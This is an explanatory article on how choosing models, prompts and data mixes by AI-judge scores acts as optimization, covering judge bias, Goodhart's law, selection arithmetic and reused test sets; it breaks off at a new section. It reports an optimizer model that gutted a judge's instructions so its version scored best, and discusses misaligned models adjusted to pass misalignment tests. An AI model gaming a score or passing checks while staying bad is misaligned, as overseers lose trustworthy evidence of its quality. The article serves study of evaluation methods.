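# How evaluation by AI judges turns into optimization when developers select models by the score

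## How an evaluation score starts to steer development

An AI judge is an automatic evaluator, usually a language model, that scores or compares another model's answers. Developers use judges to measure how good a system is, and many also use the scores to decide which version to keep. Choosing versions by score is a form of optimization, even if no model trains on the scores. If a team makes many versions and always keeps the one that scores highest, the product drifts towards whatever the judge rewards. How far it drifts, and whether that helps or hurts users, depends on how closely the scores follow quality and how extensively the team searches.

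In a hypothetical but typical project, a company wants an assistant that answers its customers' questions. It starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company then does post-training, which is further training on chosen examples and feedback so that the model follows instructions and holds a conversation. Every few hours, the training software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The team does three training runs, each with a different data mix (the proportions of support conversations, general questions and so on among the examples) and different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how strongly each example changes the model). The team considers four checkpoints from each run, so it has twelve to choose from.

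To compare its checkpoints, the team writes 200 customer questions and has a judge score each checkpoint's answers from 1 to 10 against a written list of criteria. Checkpoint 7 averages 7.9 and checkpoint 4 averages 7.8, so the team ships checkpoint 7. That choice also sets the data mix for the next run, which will start from the second mix because checkpoint 7 came from it. The engineers then read the lowest-scoring answers along with the judge's written reasons. Many of the reasons mention missing detail, so the engineers add a line asking for fuller answers to the prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. They rerun the 200 questions, the average rises to 8.2, and they keep the line. Another line, asking for a plainer tone, lowers the average by 0.1, so they delete it. For the next training run, they add examples that resemble the high-scoring answers and plan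 to stop training when the average stops rising.

An evaluation score steers development once developers use it to decide which checkpoint to ship, which data mix and prompt edits to keep, what to try next and when to stop. The developer loop is this cycle of making versions, scoring them, keeping the best and using the scores to design the next ones. A candidate is anything the team might keep, whether a checkpoint, a prompt, a data mix or a setting.

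### Why a model does the scoring

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, compares three kinds of grader. Code that checks an answer against a rule is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Model-based graders fall between the two. They can handle open-ended answers and nuance, but their scores vary from run to run and need calibration against people. A customer's question about a late parcel has many good answers, which rules out an exact match, and the team in the example wants results the same afternoon.

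AI judges are cheap enough to change how often a team runs an evaluation. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent some 15,000 requests to each of five language-model judges of 2026. They paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts, and each verdict took roughly three to six seconds. At those rates, scoring twelve checkpoints on 200 questions costs less than $20. Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, are cheaper still. The typical language-model judge in their test cost 37 times as much. A team using an AI judge can rescore after every edit, which it would hesitate to do if it had to pay experts for 2,400 readings each time.

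AI judges also agree with people fairly well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to improving applications through repeated evaluation, cites a well-known early result in which GPT-4's judgments of chat assistants matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human annotators matched one another. The guide treats this as support for using judges to screen candidates in some settings, but does not extend the result to every subject or level of risk.

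### Reporting, choosing and designing

A team can use the same score in three different ways. It can report the score once, after every decision about the system is final. It can use the score to choose among finished candidates, as the team did when it shipped checkpoint 7. Or it can use the score and the judge's comments to design a new candidate, as it did with the line asking for fuller answers.

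A judge that is good enough for reporting can be poor at choosing between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested generating several answers to one prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. One judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with measured quality, and teams often take a correlation like that as evidence that a judge is safe to optimize against. Choosing by its scores captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. An overall correlation reflects both how well a judge tells easy prompts from hard ones and how well it tells good answers to the same prompt from bad ones, and only the second ability helps with choosing. The experiment compared single answers rather than checkpoints, but a team comparing checkpoints also needs a judge that can separate candidates that are often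 very close.

The score influences development more when developers use it to design new candidates than when they use it only to choose among existing ones. Choosing can at most return the best-scoring existing candidate, whereas each new design can contain more of whatever scored well last time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, calls the result adaptive overfitting, in which repeated evaluation and tuning let information about the benchmark into decisions about the model, even if no test question enters the training data. Anthropic's guide describes the same activity approvingly, saying that tests with a low initial pass rate give a team "a hill to climb".

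This loop can run without people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system meant to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to those of human experts. One model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, reran the judge and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the model removed most of the substance from the instructions, and the selection step chose that version as the best.

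### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities. "When a measure becomes a target," Strathern wrote, "it ceases to be a good measure."

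Goodhart's law has little effect when a score is reported once and nobody shaped the system with that report in mind. A public ranking doesn't meet this condition, because developers know in advance that it is coming. Choosing among finished candidates by score makes the score a target, though a weak one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, illustrates the mildest case with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height is only partly correlated with skill, so the coach should expect the tallest recruits to play somewhat less well than their height suggests, but drafting by height still works better than drafting at random.

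Designing candidates from the score invites a worse failure, because a correlation that holds among ordinary candidates may not hold among extraordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* points out that the correlation may appear to hold under weak optimization and then fail under strong optimization. A judge that ranked the first twelve checkpoints sensibly may therefore rank badly after twenty rounds of redesign, when the candidates no longer resemble those the team used to check it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a production system in which one prompt rewrite that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its job, did not change.

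Goodhart's law is an adage that overstates the case if read as a theorem, since teams do improve their products by optimizing for a score. What matters is how far choosing by the score, rather than at random, shifts what the team keeps (the selection pressure), and how much of that shift is real quality. The next section covers the theory of how large the shift is.

### Sampling noise and judge bias

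A score can mislead a team through sampling noise or through judge bias, and the two call for different remedies.

Sampling noise is error that comes from the particular questions or the particular run. Checkpoint 7 beat checkpoint 4 by a tenth of a point, perhaps because the 200 questions happened to include several about refunds, which checkpoint 7 handles well. The judge's verdicts also vary between runs. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same pairs of answers twice, the five judges of 2026 changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions. Such noise averages out over more questions. If the gap between two checkpoints varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap over 200 questions has a standard error of 2/√200, or about 0.14, which is larger than checkpoint 7's lead. With 800 questions the standard error falls to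 0.07.

Judge bias is a systematic preference for something other than quality, such as formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Thirty pairs and two annotators are a small human baseline, but the gap between the annotators and the four judges is wide. A team that selects checkpoints with one of those four judges will favour the ones that use more bullet points.

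Some systematic errors don't affect selection. Wahi notes that a judge that gave every answer one point too many would still rank the answers correctly. A bias steers development only when it raises some candidates' scores more than others'.

If the team writes 200 new questions, Checkpoint 7's lead may vanish, since its luck on the old questions won't carry over. The judge's preference for markdown will be unchanged, and so will any advantage a candidate gets from it. Using 10,000 new questions would only measure that advantage more precisely.

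Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, put numbers on this with 350,000 judgments, in which nine judges scored a range of systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. The error in comparing systems has a variance with four parts:

$$\text{error variance}=\frac{Q}{n}+\frac{J}{m}+\frac{P}{nm}+\frac{R}{nmk}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ the number of judges and $k$ the number of times each judge scores each answer. $Q$ measures how much a system's standing depends on the question, $J$ on the judge, and $P$ on the particular pairing of question and judge. $R$ measures the variation that remains when the same judge scores the same answer again. With a single judge and unlimited questions, every part except $J$ shrinks to zero. With 30 questions, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four sets. With unlimited questions,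 it would still range from 0.40 to 1.09.

These figures are somewhat high for a team choosing a judge today, because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. The limit also applies mainly when judges score answers one at a time. When they compared two answers directly, the judge-dependent term almost disappeared, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

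Asking the same judge again does little to correct its errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that more computation per verdict steadily reduced a judge's inconsistency but left a residual bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested a small judge on deliberately tricky comparisons. A single run was right 46.3% of the time and a majority vote of five runs 48.2% of the time, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

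Adding different judges does more, up to a point. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the error in a similar way and shows that the bias term depends only on the number of judges, reaching zero once the whole panel has scored. But the formula defines each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average. If every judge favours markdown, the average does too, and the formula counts that preference as quality. The term $J$ in Anand's formula has the same limitation because it measures how judges differ from one another. Detecting a preference that all the judges share requires an anchor, a measure of quality that does not depend on them, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

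Which preferences a team should worry about depends on the judge and the task. Judges' preference for a confident tone is a long-standing concern, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists it among the documented biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for it by wording wrong answers assertively and right answers hesitantly. Three recent judges still picked the right answer 92% to 99% of the time, but only 51% to 79% of the time when the wrong answer carried invented academic citations. These were all factual questions, where a judge can use what it knows. It is still an open question whether judges resist a confident tone as well on questions without a factual answer, such as those about advice or style.

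Judges' preferences about length have changed most. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it, even when the padded answer was better. Among models slightly older than those five, Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. So the line that asked the support assistant for fuller answers might raise its score by three tenths of a point under one judge and lower it by as much under another, even though customers would read the same replies.

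## Theory: what selecting by a score does to quality and bias

Suppose a team scores thirty candidate models with one judge and keeps the highest scorer. This is best-of-N selection with N = 30. Part of the winner's lead over the average candidate will be real quality, and the rest will be luck and judge bias, which is how far the judge overrates a model. The team can calculate the size of each part if it knows how much quality, bias and luck vary across the candidates.

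### How the winner's lead divides

Write a candidate's score as the sum of three parts:

$$S=Q+B+E$$

Here $Q$ is the candidate's quality, $B$ is the judge's bias for or against it and $E$ is sampling noise. We assume that the three vary independently across candidates and follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_E$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance $\sigma_S^2=\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2$.

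The team chooses by $S$ alone. Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is a linear function of its score, and each extra point of score predicts $\sigma_Q^2/\sigma_S^2$ extra points of quality. The error in this estimate is independent of the score, so choosing by score doesn't change its average. The same reasoning applies to bias and noise, and the three fractions add up to one. On average, the winner's lead therefore divides among quality, bias and noise in proportion to their variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the two-part version of this rule, with quality and a single error term.

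The size of the lead depends on N. The highest of N draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 lies on average some distance $\kappa_N$ above the mean, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates that distance: 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.63 for 12, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying by the spread of the scores gives the winner's lead in score, and multiplying again by quality's share of the variance gives the expected gain in quality:

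$$\Delta Q=\kappa_N\,\sigma_S\cdot\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S^2}=\kappa_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, bias 0.7 and noise 0.5. The variances are 1, 0.49 and 0.25, which sum to 1.74, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.32. The highest-scoring of 30 candidates then leads the average candidate by about 2.69 points, of which 1.55 is quality, 0.76 is bias and 0.39 is noise. If the team rescores the winner on new questions, the 0.39 from noise disappears and the lead shrinks to 2.31, which still overstates the real gain in quality by about half.

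Selecting with a perfect judge would have gained 2.04, so this judge achieves 76% of the possible gain. In this model, that percentage always equals the correlation between score and quality among the competing candidates. The correlation can be much higher over a wider pool, as in the earlier experiment on competing answers.

In the example, a larger test set raises quality less than removing the judge's bias would. With unlimited questions and no noise, the quality gain rises from 1.55 to 1.67, but the bias gain also rises, from 0.76 to 0.82, because the choice follows the judge more closely, including where the judge is wrong. Removing the bias and keeping the noise would raise the quality gain to 1.83.

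*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of arithmetic on loops in which a small language model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks had exact answers, such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems, so there was no judge bias and only luck could inflate a winner's lead. Hu and Tang took 600 questions that the loop had never used, chose winners on one part and measured them on the rest. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the Gaussian formula predicted the fraction of the lead that remained on the other questions with an average error of 0.064. With 16 questions, that fraction ranged from 1% to 51%. The formula overestimated it when a few rewrites were extremely bad, because those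 rewrites made the overall spread in quality larger than the spread among the best candidates, where the choice happens.

### Rounds that build on the winner

The support team in the earlier example started each round from the last winner. In the simplest model of this process, each round produces three new candidates scattered around the last winner, and the team keeps the best one.

Ten such rounds take thirty evaluations, the same as one best-of-30 choice. Each round adds 0.64 of quality and 0.31 of bias, and these gains accumulate because the next round starts from the winner. Noise does not accumulate if each round uses new questions, since luck in the previous winner's score does not carry over. After ten rounds, the team has gained about four times as much quality and bias as it would have from a single best-of-30 choice.

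| Thirty evaluations spent on | Rise in score | Quality | Judge bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best-of-30 choice | 2.69 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-3 | 9.72 | 6.42 | 3.14 | 0.16 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-3 in a mature project | 5.32 | 0.38 | 4.70 | 0.24 |

The gain from a single choice among $N$ candidates grows no faster than $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so a team has to square $N$ to raise that ceiling by 41%. The gain from repeated rounds grows in proportion to the number of rounds. To match ten rounds of best-of-3 with one choice from the original pool, the team would need tens of quadrillions of candidates. This is why iterating works so well, and the same arithmetic applies to the bias.

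The last row of the table shows what happens when real improvements become scarce. Early in a project, candidates differ a lot in quality because there are large faults to fix. Later, most are about equally good, though they may vary as much as ever in length, layout and tone. In this row, the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2, while bias stays at 0.7 and noise at 0.5. The variance of bias is then 0.49 and that of quality 0.04, so each round adds about twelve times as much bias as quality (0.47 against 0.04). The score still climbs at more than half its earlier pace, so a team that watches only the score would think the project was healthy. But more than 90% of the lasting improvement in the score now comes from the judge's bias.

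These numbers illustrate a mechanism. The three standard deviations are not measurements, and they would differ for another judge. The calculation also assumes that new candidates are on average as good as their parent, that they inherit its quality and bias in full, that the spread stays the same from round to round, and that the team writes new questions every time. If the team keeps the old questions, luck accumulates as well, as the literature on reused test sets describes. Some of these assumptions exaggerate the problem, because judge bias cannot grow forever on a scale that ends at 10, and an answer can hold only so many bullet points. The model also assumes that candidates vary at random, which understates the problem. Engineers who read the judge's comments will make the changes those comments recommend, which moves both quality and bias faster than the model allows.

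### When selection makes the product worse

In the illustration, quality rises more and more slowly but never falls. This pattern follows from the assumptions and can fail in at least three ways.

Most proposed changes are harmful. In the loops that Hu and Tang ran, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. When they started a newer model from an instruction that was already competent, 5% of its rewrites for sorting questions were improvements. For a set of banking queries, 45% were improvements, but only 5% were better by more than two points. These results support the assumption that real gains are rare in a mature project. They also show that the illustration was generous in assuming that a typical new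 candidate matches its parent. In the last row of the table, an average loss of 0.04 per round would cancel the gain in quality.

Noise lets some harmful changes through. A change that makes the system worse by one standard error of the test will pass a keep-if-better rule about 16% of the time, and when it passes, it will appear to help by about half a standard error on average. The support team's comparison had a standard error of 0.14 points, so a prompt line that truly made the system 0.14 points worse would pass about one time in six and, when it did, show an average gain of 0.07. Hu and Tang study the extreme case, in which all candidates are equally harmful. When each round uses new questions, performance declines steadily even though every accepted change appears to help.

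The textbook remedy is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold, and to set that threshold higher when typical changes are harmful and candidates barely differ. Hu and Tang derived the threshold and tested a version calibrated on pilot runs. It improved isolated decisions, but over whole runs with 16 questions it ended 2.1 points below the simple rule of keeping any change that scores better, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Their runs reused the same questions, which the theory does not cover.

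Selection can also lower quality when the features that please the judge harm users. Suppose the judge rewards long replies and customers find them tiresome. Quality and bias then have a negative correlation $\rho$ across candidates, and the gain in quality becomes

$$\Delta Q=\kappa_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}{\sigma_S}$$

which is negative whenever $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_Q/\sigma_B$. In the early project that ratio is 1.43, and since no correlation can go below −1, selection always helps. In the mature project it is 0.29, so a mild conflict between the judge's taste and the customers' is enough to turn each round into a loss. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves the general version for Gaussian variables without assuming independence: as long as quality varies more than the error does, pushing up the score pushes up quality too. It calls this case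 benign.

The third failure comes from assuming that the judge's errors follow a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Real judges may have a few blind spots so large that a candidate that hits one outscores everything else. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law is weak when the error is Gaussian, but that with a power-law error, where extreme values are far more common, the score can become negatively correlated with quality as selection tightens. Its rule of thumb for power-law errors is that keeping less than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive, even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99. Choosing the best of 30 candidates keeps only the top 3%, well below that threshold.

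Gao and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in practice. When they optimized language models against a learned judge of human preferences, quality rose at first and then fell, whereas the Gaussian rule predicts that it would keep rising. They concluded that either the errors did not fit the rule's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

### How much information one choice carries

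Information theory measures selection pressure in bits, without assuming a bell curve. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Naming one of 30 candidates takes at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. If a team learns nothing from the judge except which candidate won, the judge's preferences, good and bad, can contribute at most about 4.9 bits to the product in that round.

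Ten rounds of best-of-3 can carry up to 15.8 bits for the same thirty evaluations. Most teams also see much more than which candidate won. A list of 200 separate scores from 1 to 10 can carry up to 664 bits about a single candidate, not counting the judge's written reasons. These figures are upper limits, and scores on different questions overlap a great deal, but they show why designing candidates from detailed feedback exerts more optimization pressure than choosing among finished ones.

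Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect information to error. They study an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and then decides which to report, and they prove that the average error of the reported estimate is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each estimate and $I$ is the information, counted with natural logarithms, that the choice contains about that noise. If all the candidates are equally good, choosing the top one of $m$ uses $\log m$, which gives the square-root-of-log growth of the last section but one. For 30 equal candidates and a noise of 0.5, the bound is 1.30 and the true inflation is 1.02. When the candidates really differ, the choice depends less on noise and the inflation is smaller. If one candidate is so much better that it would win on any set of questions, its victory contains no information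 about the noise, and its score is honest. Russo and Zou count as noise only what would change in a replication. A judge's bias would recur every time, so the bound does not limit it.

A second measure compares the distribution of outcomes before and after selection. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a new distribution $q$ from an old one $p$ is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

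The ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ is how many times as likely outcome $y$ has become. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over outcomes drawn from the new distribution, and it is zero when the distribution hasn't changed.

For best-of-n selection, the calculation is short. Rank all possible candidates by score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A random candidate's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the winner of $n$ draws has a percentile with density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

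$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n=30$ this comes to 2.43 in natural logarithms, or 3.5 bits. The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though several earlier papers used it as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The bound is not exact because the same output can be drawn more than once. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely, as with long texts.

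Selection can only raise the odds of getting models that a team's training already produces. If a certain kind of model turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a team that picks the best of 30 will select it at most 30 times in 10,000. So even if a judge has a large blind spot, a single round of selection will seldom find a model that exploits it if ordinary training seldom produces one.

Beirami and colleagues derive the bound for a system that generates $n$ replies to one prompt and returns the best. A developer who picks one of 30 checkpoints is sampling from the distribution over checkpoints, so the bound limits how unusual the chosen checkpoint can be among those the team's process tends to produce, but not how much its answers differ from those of the other checkpoints. If one checkpoint in thirty writes every reply as a bulleted list, the team may ship it, and then every customer gets bulleted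 lists. The divergence over candidates would be at most 2.43, but the divergence over answers could be far larger. The bound also applies separately to each round, because the next candidates come from a new starting point.

### Selecting by a test and training on it

The researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that selecting models by a score differs from training on the score in kind, not just in strength. He was writing about tests for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the reasoning applies to any quality that a test detects imperfectly.

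Suppose that 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a good model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Suppose also that a tiny change to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can turn any bad model that fails the test into one that passes but is still bad.

The developer could train the model with a penalty for failing the test. Training tends toward the smallest change that removes the penalty, which for a bad model is a tiny change that makes it pass without making it good. Nearly every model will then pass, good or bad, so passing isn't evidence of quality and the chance that the model is good stays at about 10%.

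Or the developer could keep the test out of training, apply it once at the end, discard the model if it fails, and start again with another idea. The odds of good to bad begin at 10 to 90. A good model is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one, so by Bayes' rule the odds among models that pass are 90 to 90, and the chance that the shipped model is good is 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six of them on average.

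MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence will probably find one, but putting up a poster that offers a large reward for the translation will mostly attract people who have looked it up.

The advantage depends on the test and on how common good models are. When a critic suggested that good models might be rarer and tests worse, MacDermott agreed that the gain could be very small. For example, if 1% of models are good and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, selecting a model that passes raises the chance of getting a good one to about 2%. Several tests with independent errors would do better, though judges often share their errors.

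Another objection is that ideas tend to succeed or fail together. A laboratory's training ideas come from the same people, use the same methods and all depend on how hard the problem is. In the extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, the chance that it is good is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a passing model, and it will be good exactly 10% of the time, no better than with training on the test. MacDermott answered that the argument concerns situations in which some ideas work and others don't, and that even if the problem is easy, probably not every idea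 will work.

This objection also applies to judges of quality. The twelve checkpoints in the support example came from three runs of one team's recipe, so they probably share most of their faults. Selection can only act on the differences among them, and if they differ little in quality, the result is the same as for the mature project.

A published reply to MacDermott argues that training on a test can be better than using it only to select models. The odds that a shipped model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate. Training on the test lowers that ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, selection raises the chance of shipping a good model from 10% to 50%. If training on the test instead raised the share of good models to 60% and made the test useless, the developer would end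 with 60%. If it raised the share to only 30%, selection would be better. The reply adds that almost any training objective already contains rough measures of good behaviour, so training signals and tests cannot be cleanly separated. It also notes that a developer who can make only one or two training runs cannot rely on discarding failures.

MacDermott seems right that selection preserves the meaning of a test in a way that training may not, but only if the candidates don't depend on the test. The reply also seems right that preserving a test's meaning doesn't guarantee a good model. Neither settles how much a given kind of training improves the starting odds, which is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot from one test to another.

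Real developer loops fall between resampling and training, as MacDermott acknowledged. Developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they want the highest score rather than any passing one. Shipping the best of twelve finished checkpoints is close to resampling, because the judge had no influence on the training runs. Keeping or deleting prompt lines one at a time is closer to training, because every round starts from the last winner. Adding a request for fuller answers after the judge marks answers down for missing detail is closer still, because the engineers have altered a failing candidate so that it passes, as training does. An automatic optimizer that rewrites a prompt hundreds of times against one judge is close to training even though it never changes the model's weights.

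MacDermott's numbers extend to this middle ground. Suppose redesign makes some fraction of failing models pass without changing whether they are good. If the fraction is a tenth, the chance that a passing model is good falls from 50% to 35%. If it is half, the chance falls to 16%. Even a little adaptation therefore makes a pass much weaker evidence of quality, at least when the redesign fixes only the symptom that the test detects. When the judge's complaint is accurate and the engineers fix the underlying fault, the odds that a model is good before testing improve as well, and most useful product development works this way. Developers cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

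### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can act on a judge's scores by training a model's weights, by selecting among outputs, or by rewriting the prompt. In September 2026, Wahi compared the three in one framework and found that they can't be ranked in general by how prone they are to exploiting the judge.

The framework describes each method by the set of behaviours it can reach within a given budget, and describes exploitation by the gap between the judge's average score and true quality. One result limits how much this gap can grow. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, and the optimized system's answers have a KL divergence of $d$ from the original system's, then the gap changes by at most

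$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

The bound covers all three methods, but it is loose. Errors lie within a range of width $M$, so the gap can never change by more than $M$, and the formula gives a tighter limit only when $d$ is below 2. It limits the change to just under half of $M$ for best-of-3, but gives no limit tighter than $M$ for best-of-20 and beyond.

It also applies only if developers control the divergence in behaviour. Teams that optimize prompts often cap the number of edits or the length of the text instead, and Wahi warns against treating these caps as equivalent to a limit on divergence. One short line can change every answer, while a long addition may change almost none.

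The framework does imply that if method B can reach every behaviour that method A can, B's worst possible gap is at least as large as A's. This doesn't establish that training is the most dangerous method, even though weights can express so much. Whether one method's reachable behaviours include another's depends on the model, the prompts and the computing budget, and a method that could in principle reach a terrible exploit may never find it.

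The distance a method moves from the starting point also doesn't reliably show how much the judge will overestimate quality. Wahi constructs a case with three possible outputs, all equally good and equally likely, where the judge wrongly gives a point to the second. One method can move a long way, but only towards the first output, while the other can move a very short way towards the second. The first method's greatest divergence from the start is 0.280, and the judge's largest overestimate for it is 0.33. The second method's greatest divergence is only 0.013, but the largest overestimate is 0.40. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains weights by reward, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using the divergence to compare methods.

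A second example with five possible outputs makes the role of the judge clearer. Wahi assigns each output a starting probability and a true quality, and then scores them with two different faulty judges:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
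| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A scores common outputs sensibly but gets two rare ones badly wrong. Judge B scores every output sensibly except the most common one, which is worthless. Average quality before any optimization is 0.31.

Under judge A, best-of-n selection raises quality to a peak of 0.68 when $n$ is 8, because eight draws usually include the excellent output c and often miss d and e. Quality falls to 0.50 with 30 draws and to 0.29 with 100, slightly worse than with no selection. As $n$ grows further, it approaches 0.10, the quality of output e. Wahi's stand-in for training can redistribute probability freely, and quality similarly rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 by the strongest setting tried. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability in only one direction and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60, the highest final quality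 of the three methods.

Even limited methods are unsafe with Judge B. Its error is on an output that the system already produces half the time, so no method has to search for it. Best-of-3 cuts quality from 0.31 to about 0.10. The limited prompting method ends at a quality of 0.04, with a judge score of 0.87.

The example uses toy distributions and simplified mathematical stand-ins for training and prompting, so we can learn little from it about how often real systems go wrong. But it does refute any general ranking of the methods by harm. Which method does most harm depends on where the judge's errors are, which behaviours the method can reach and how well it searches. According to Wahi, published comparisons don't show which method is most harmful because their tasks, feedback and computing budgets differ. One experiment found that reinforcement learning exploited a social-media reward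 25 times as much as other methods did, but Wahi treats this result as specific to that experiment.

Many products combine the three methods, which can remove the protections each has on its own. A team may optimize a prompt against a judge, have the same judge pick the best of several replies, and later train the next model on those picks. If the new prompt makes a rare trick common, best-of-n selection will find it easily, because the limit on best-of-n is relative to the system with the new prompt, not the original one. Training on the selected replies then puts the trick in the weights, where nobody can read it.

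## The record of reused test sets

Most of the calculations so far assumed new questions in every round, so one winner's luck did not carry over to the next. Many teams reuse their questions, because new ones take effort to write and scores from different months are comparable only if the questions stay the same. The support team will probably run its 200 questions for months, and each version it tests will depend partly on how earlier versions scored on them. This is called adaptive reuse, and it lets luck accumulate. Machine learning researchers have worked this way for decades, mostly with tests that have fixed right answers, and several groups have since measured how much it inflated the scores.

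### How bad reuse could be

Suppose a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions returns only a total score, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%, and the luckiest scores about 55%. The contestant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that each sheet is slightly better than chance on this test. Finally, they answer each question with the majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. Because the small advantages add up, the combined sheet scores about 79%, but it would score 50% on new questions.

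Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved general limits on this kind of inflation in 2015. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a simple version. Suppose the final model must come from a list of $M$ possible models, and the list itself does not depend on the test items. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list has a test score (on a scale from 0 to 1) that differs from its true average by at most

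$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test items. A team that writes down 1,000 candidates before testing any of them has $M=1{,}000$. With 1,000 questions and $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is about 7 percentage points.

A team that designs each candidate after seeing the last result has a far longer list, because each result can lead to a different next candidate. Even if the team learns only "better" or "worse" each time, 1,000 rounds allow $2^{1000}$ sequences of results. The limit is then 59 points, well above the contestant's 29 points of fake skill. But the limit has to cover every possible analyst, including one who is trying to cheat, so only measurement can show how close ordinary researchers come to it.

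### Two image tests, rebuilt

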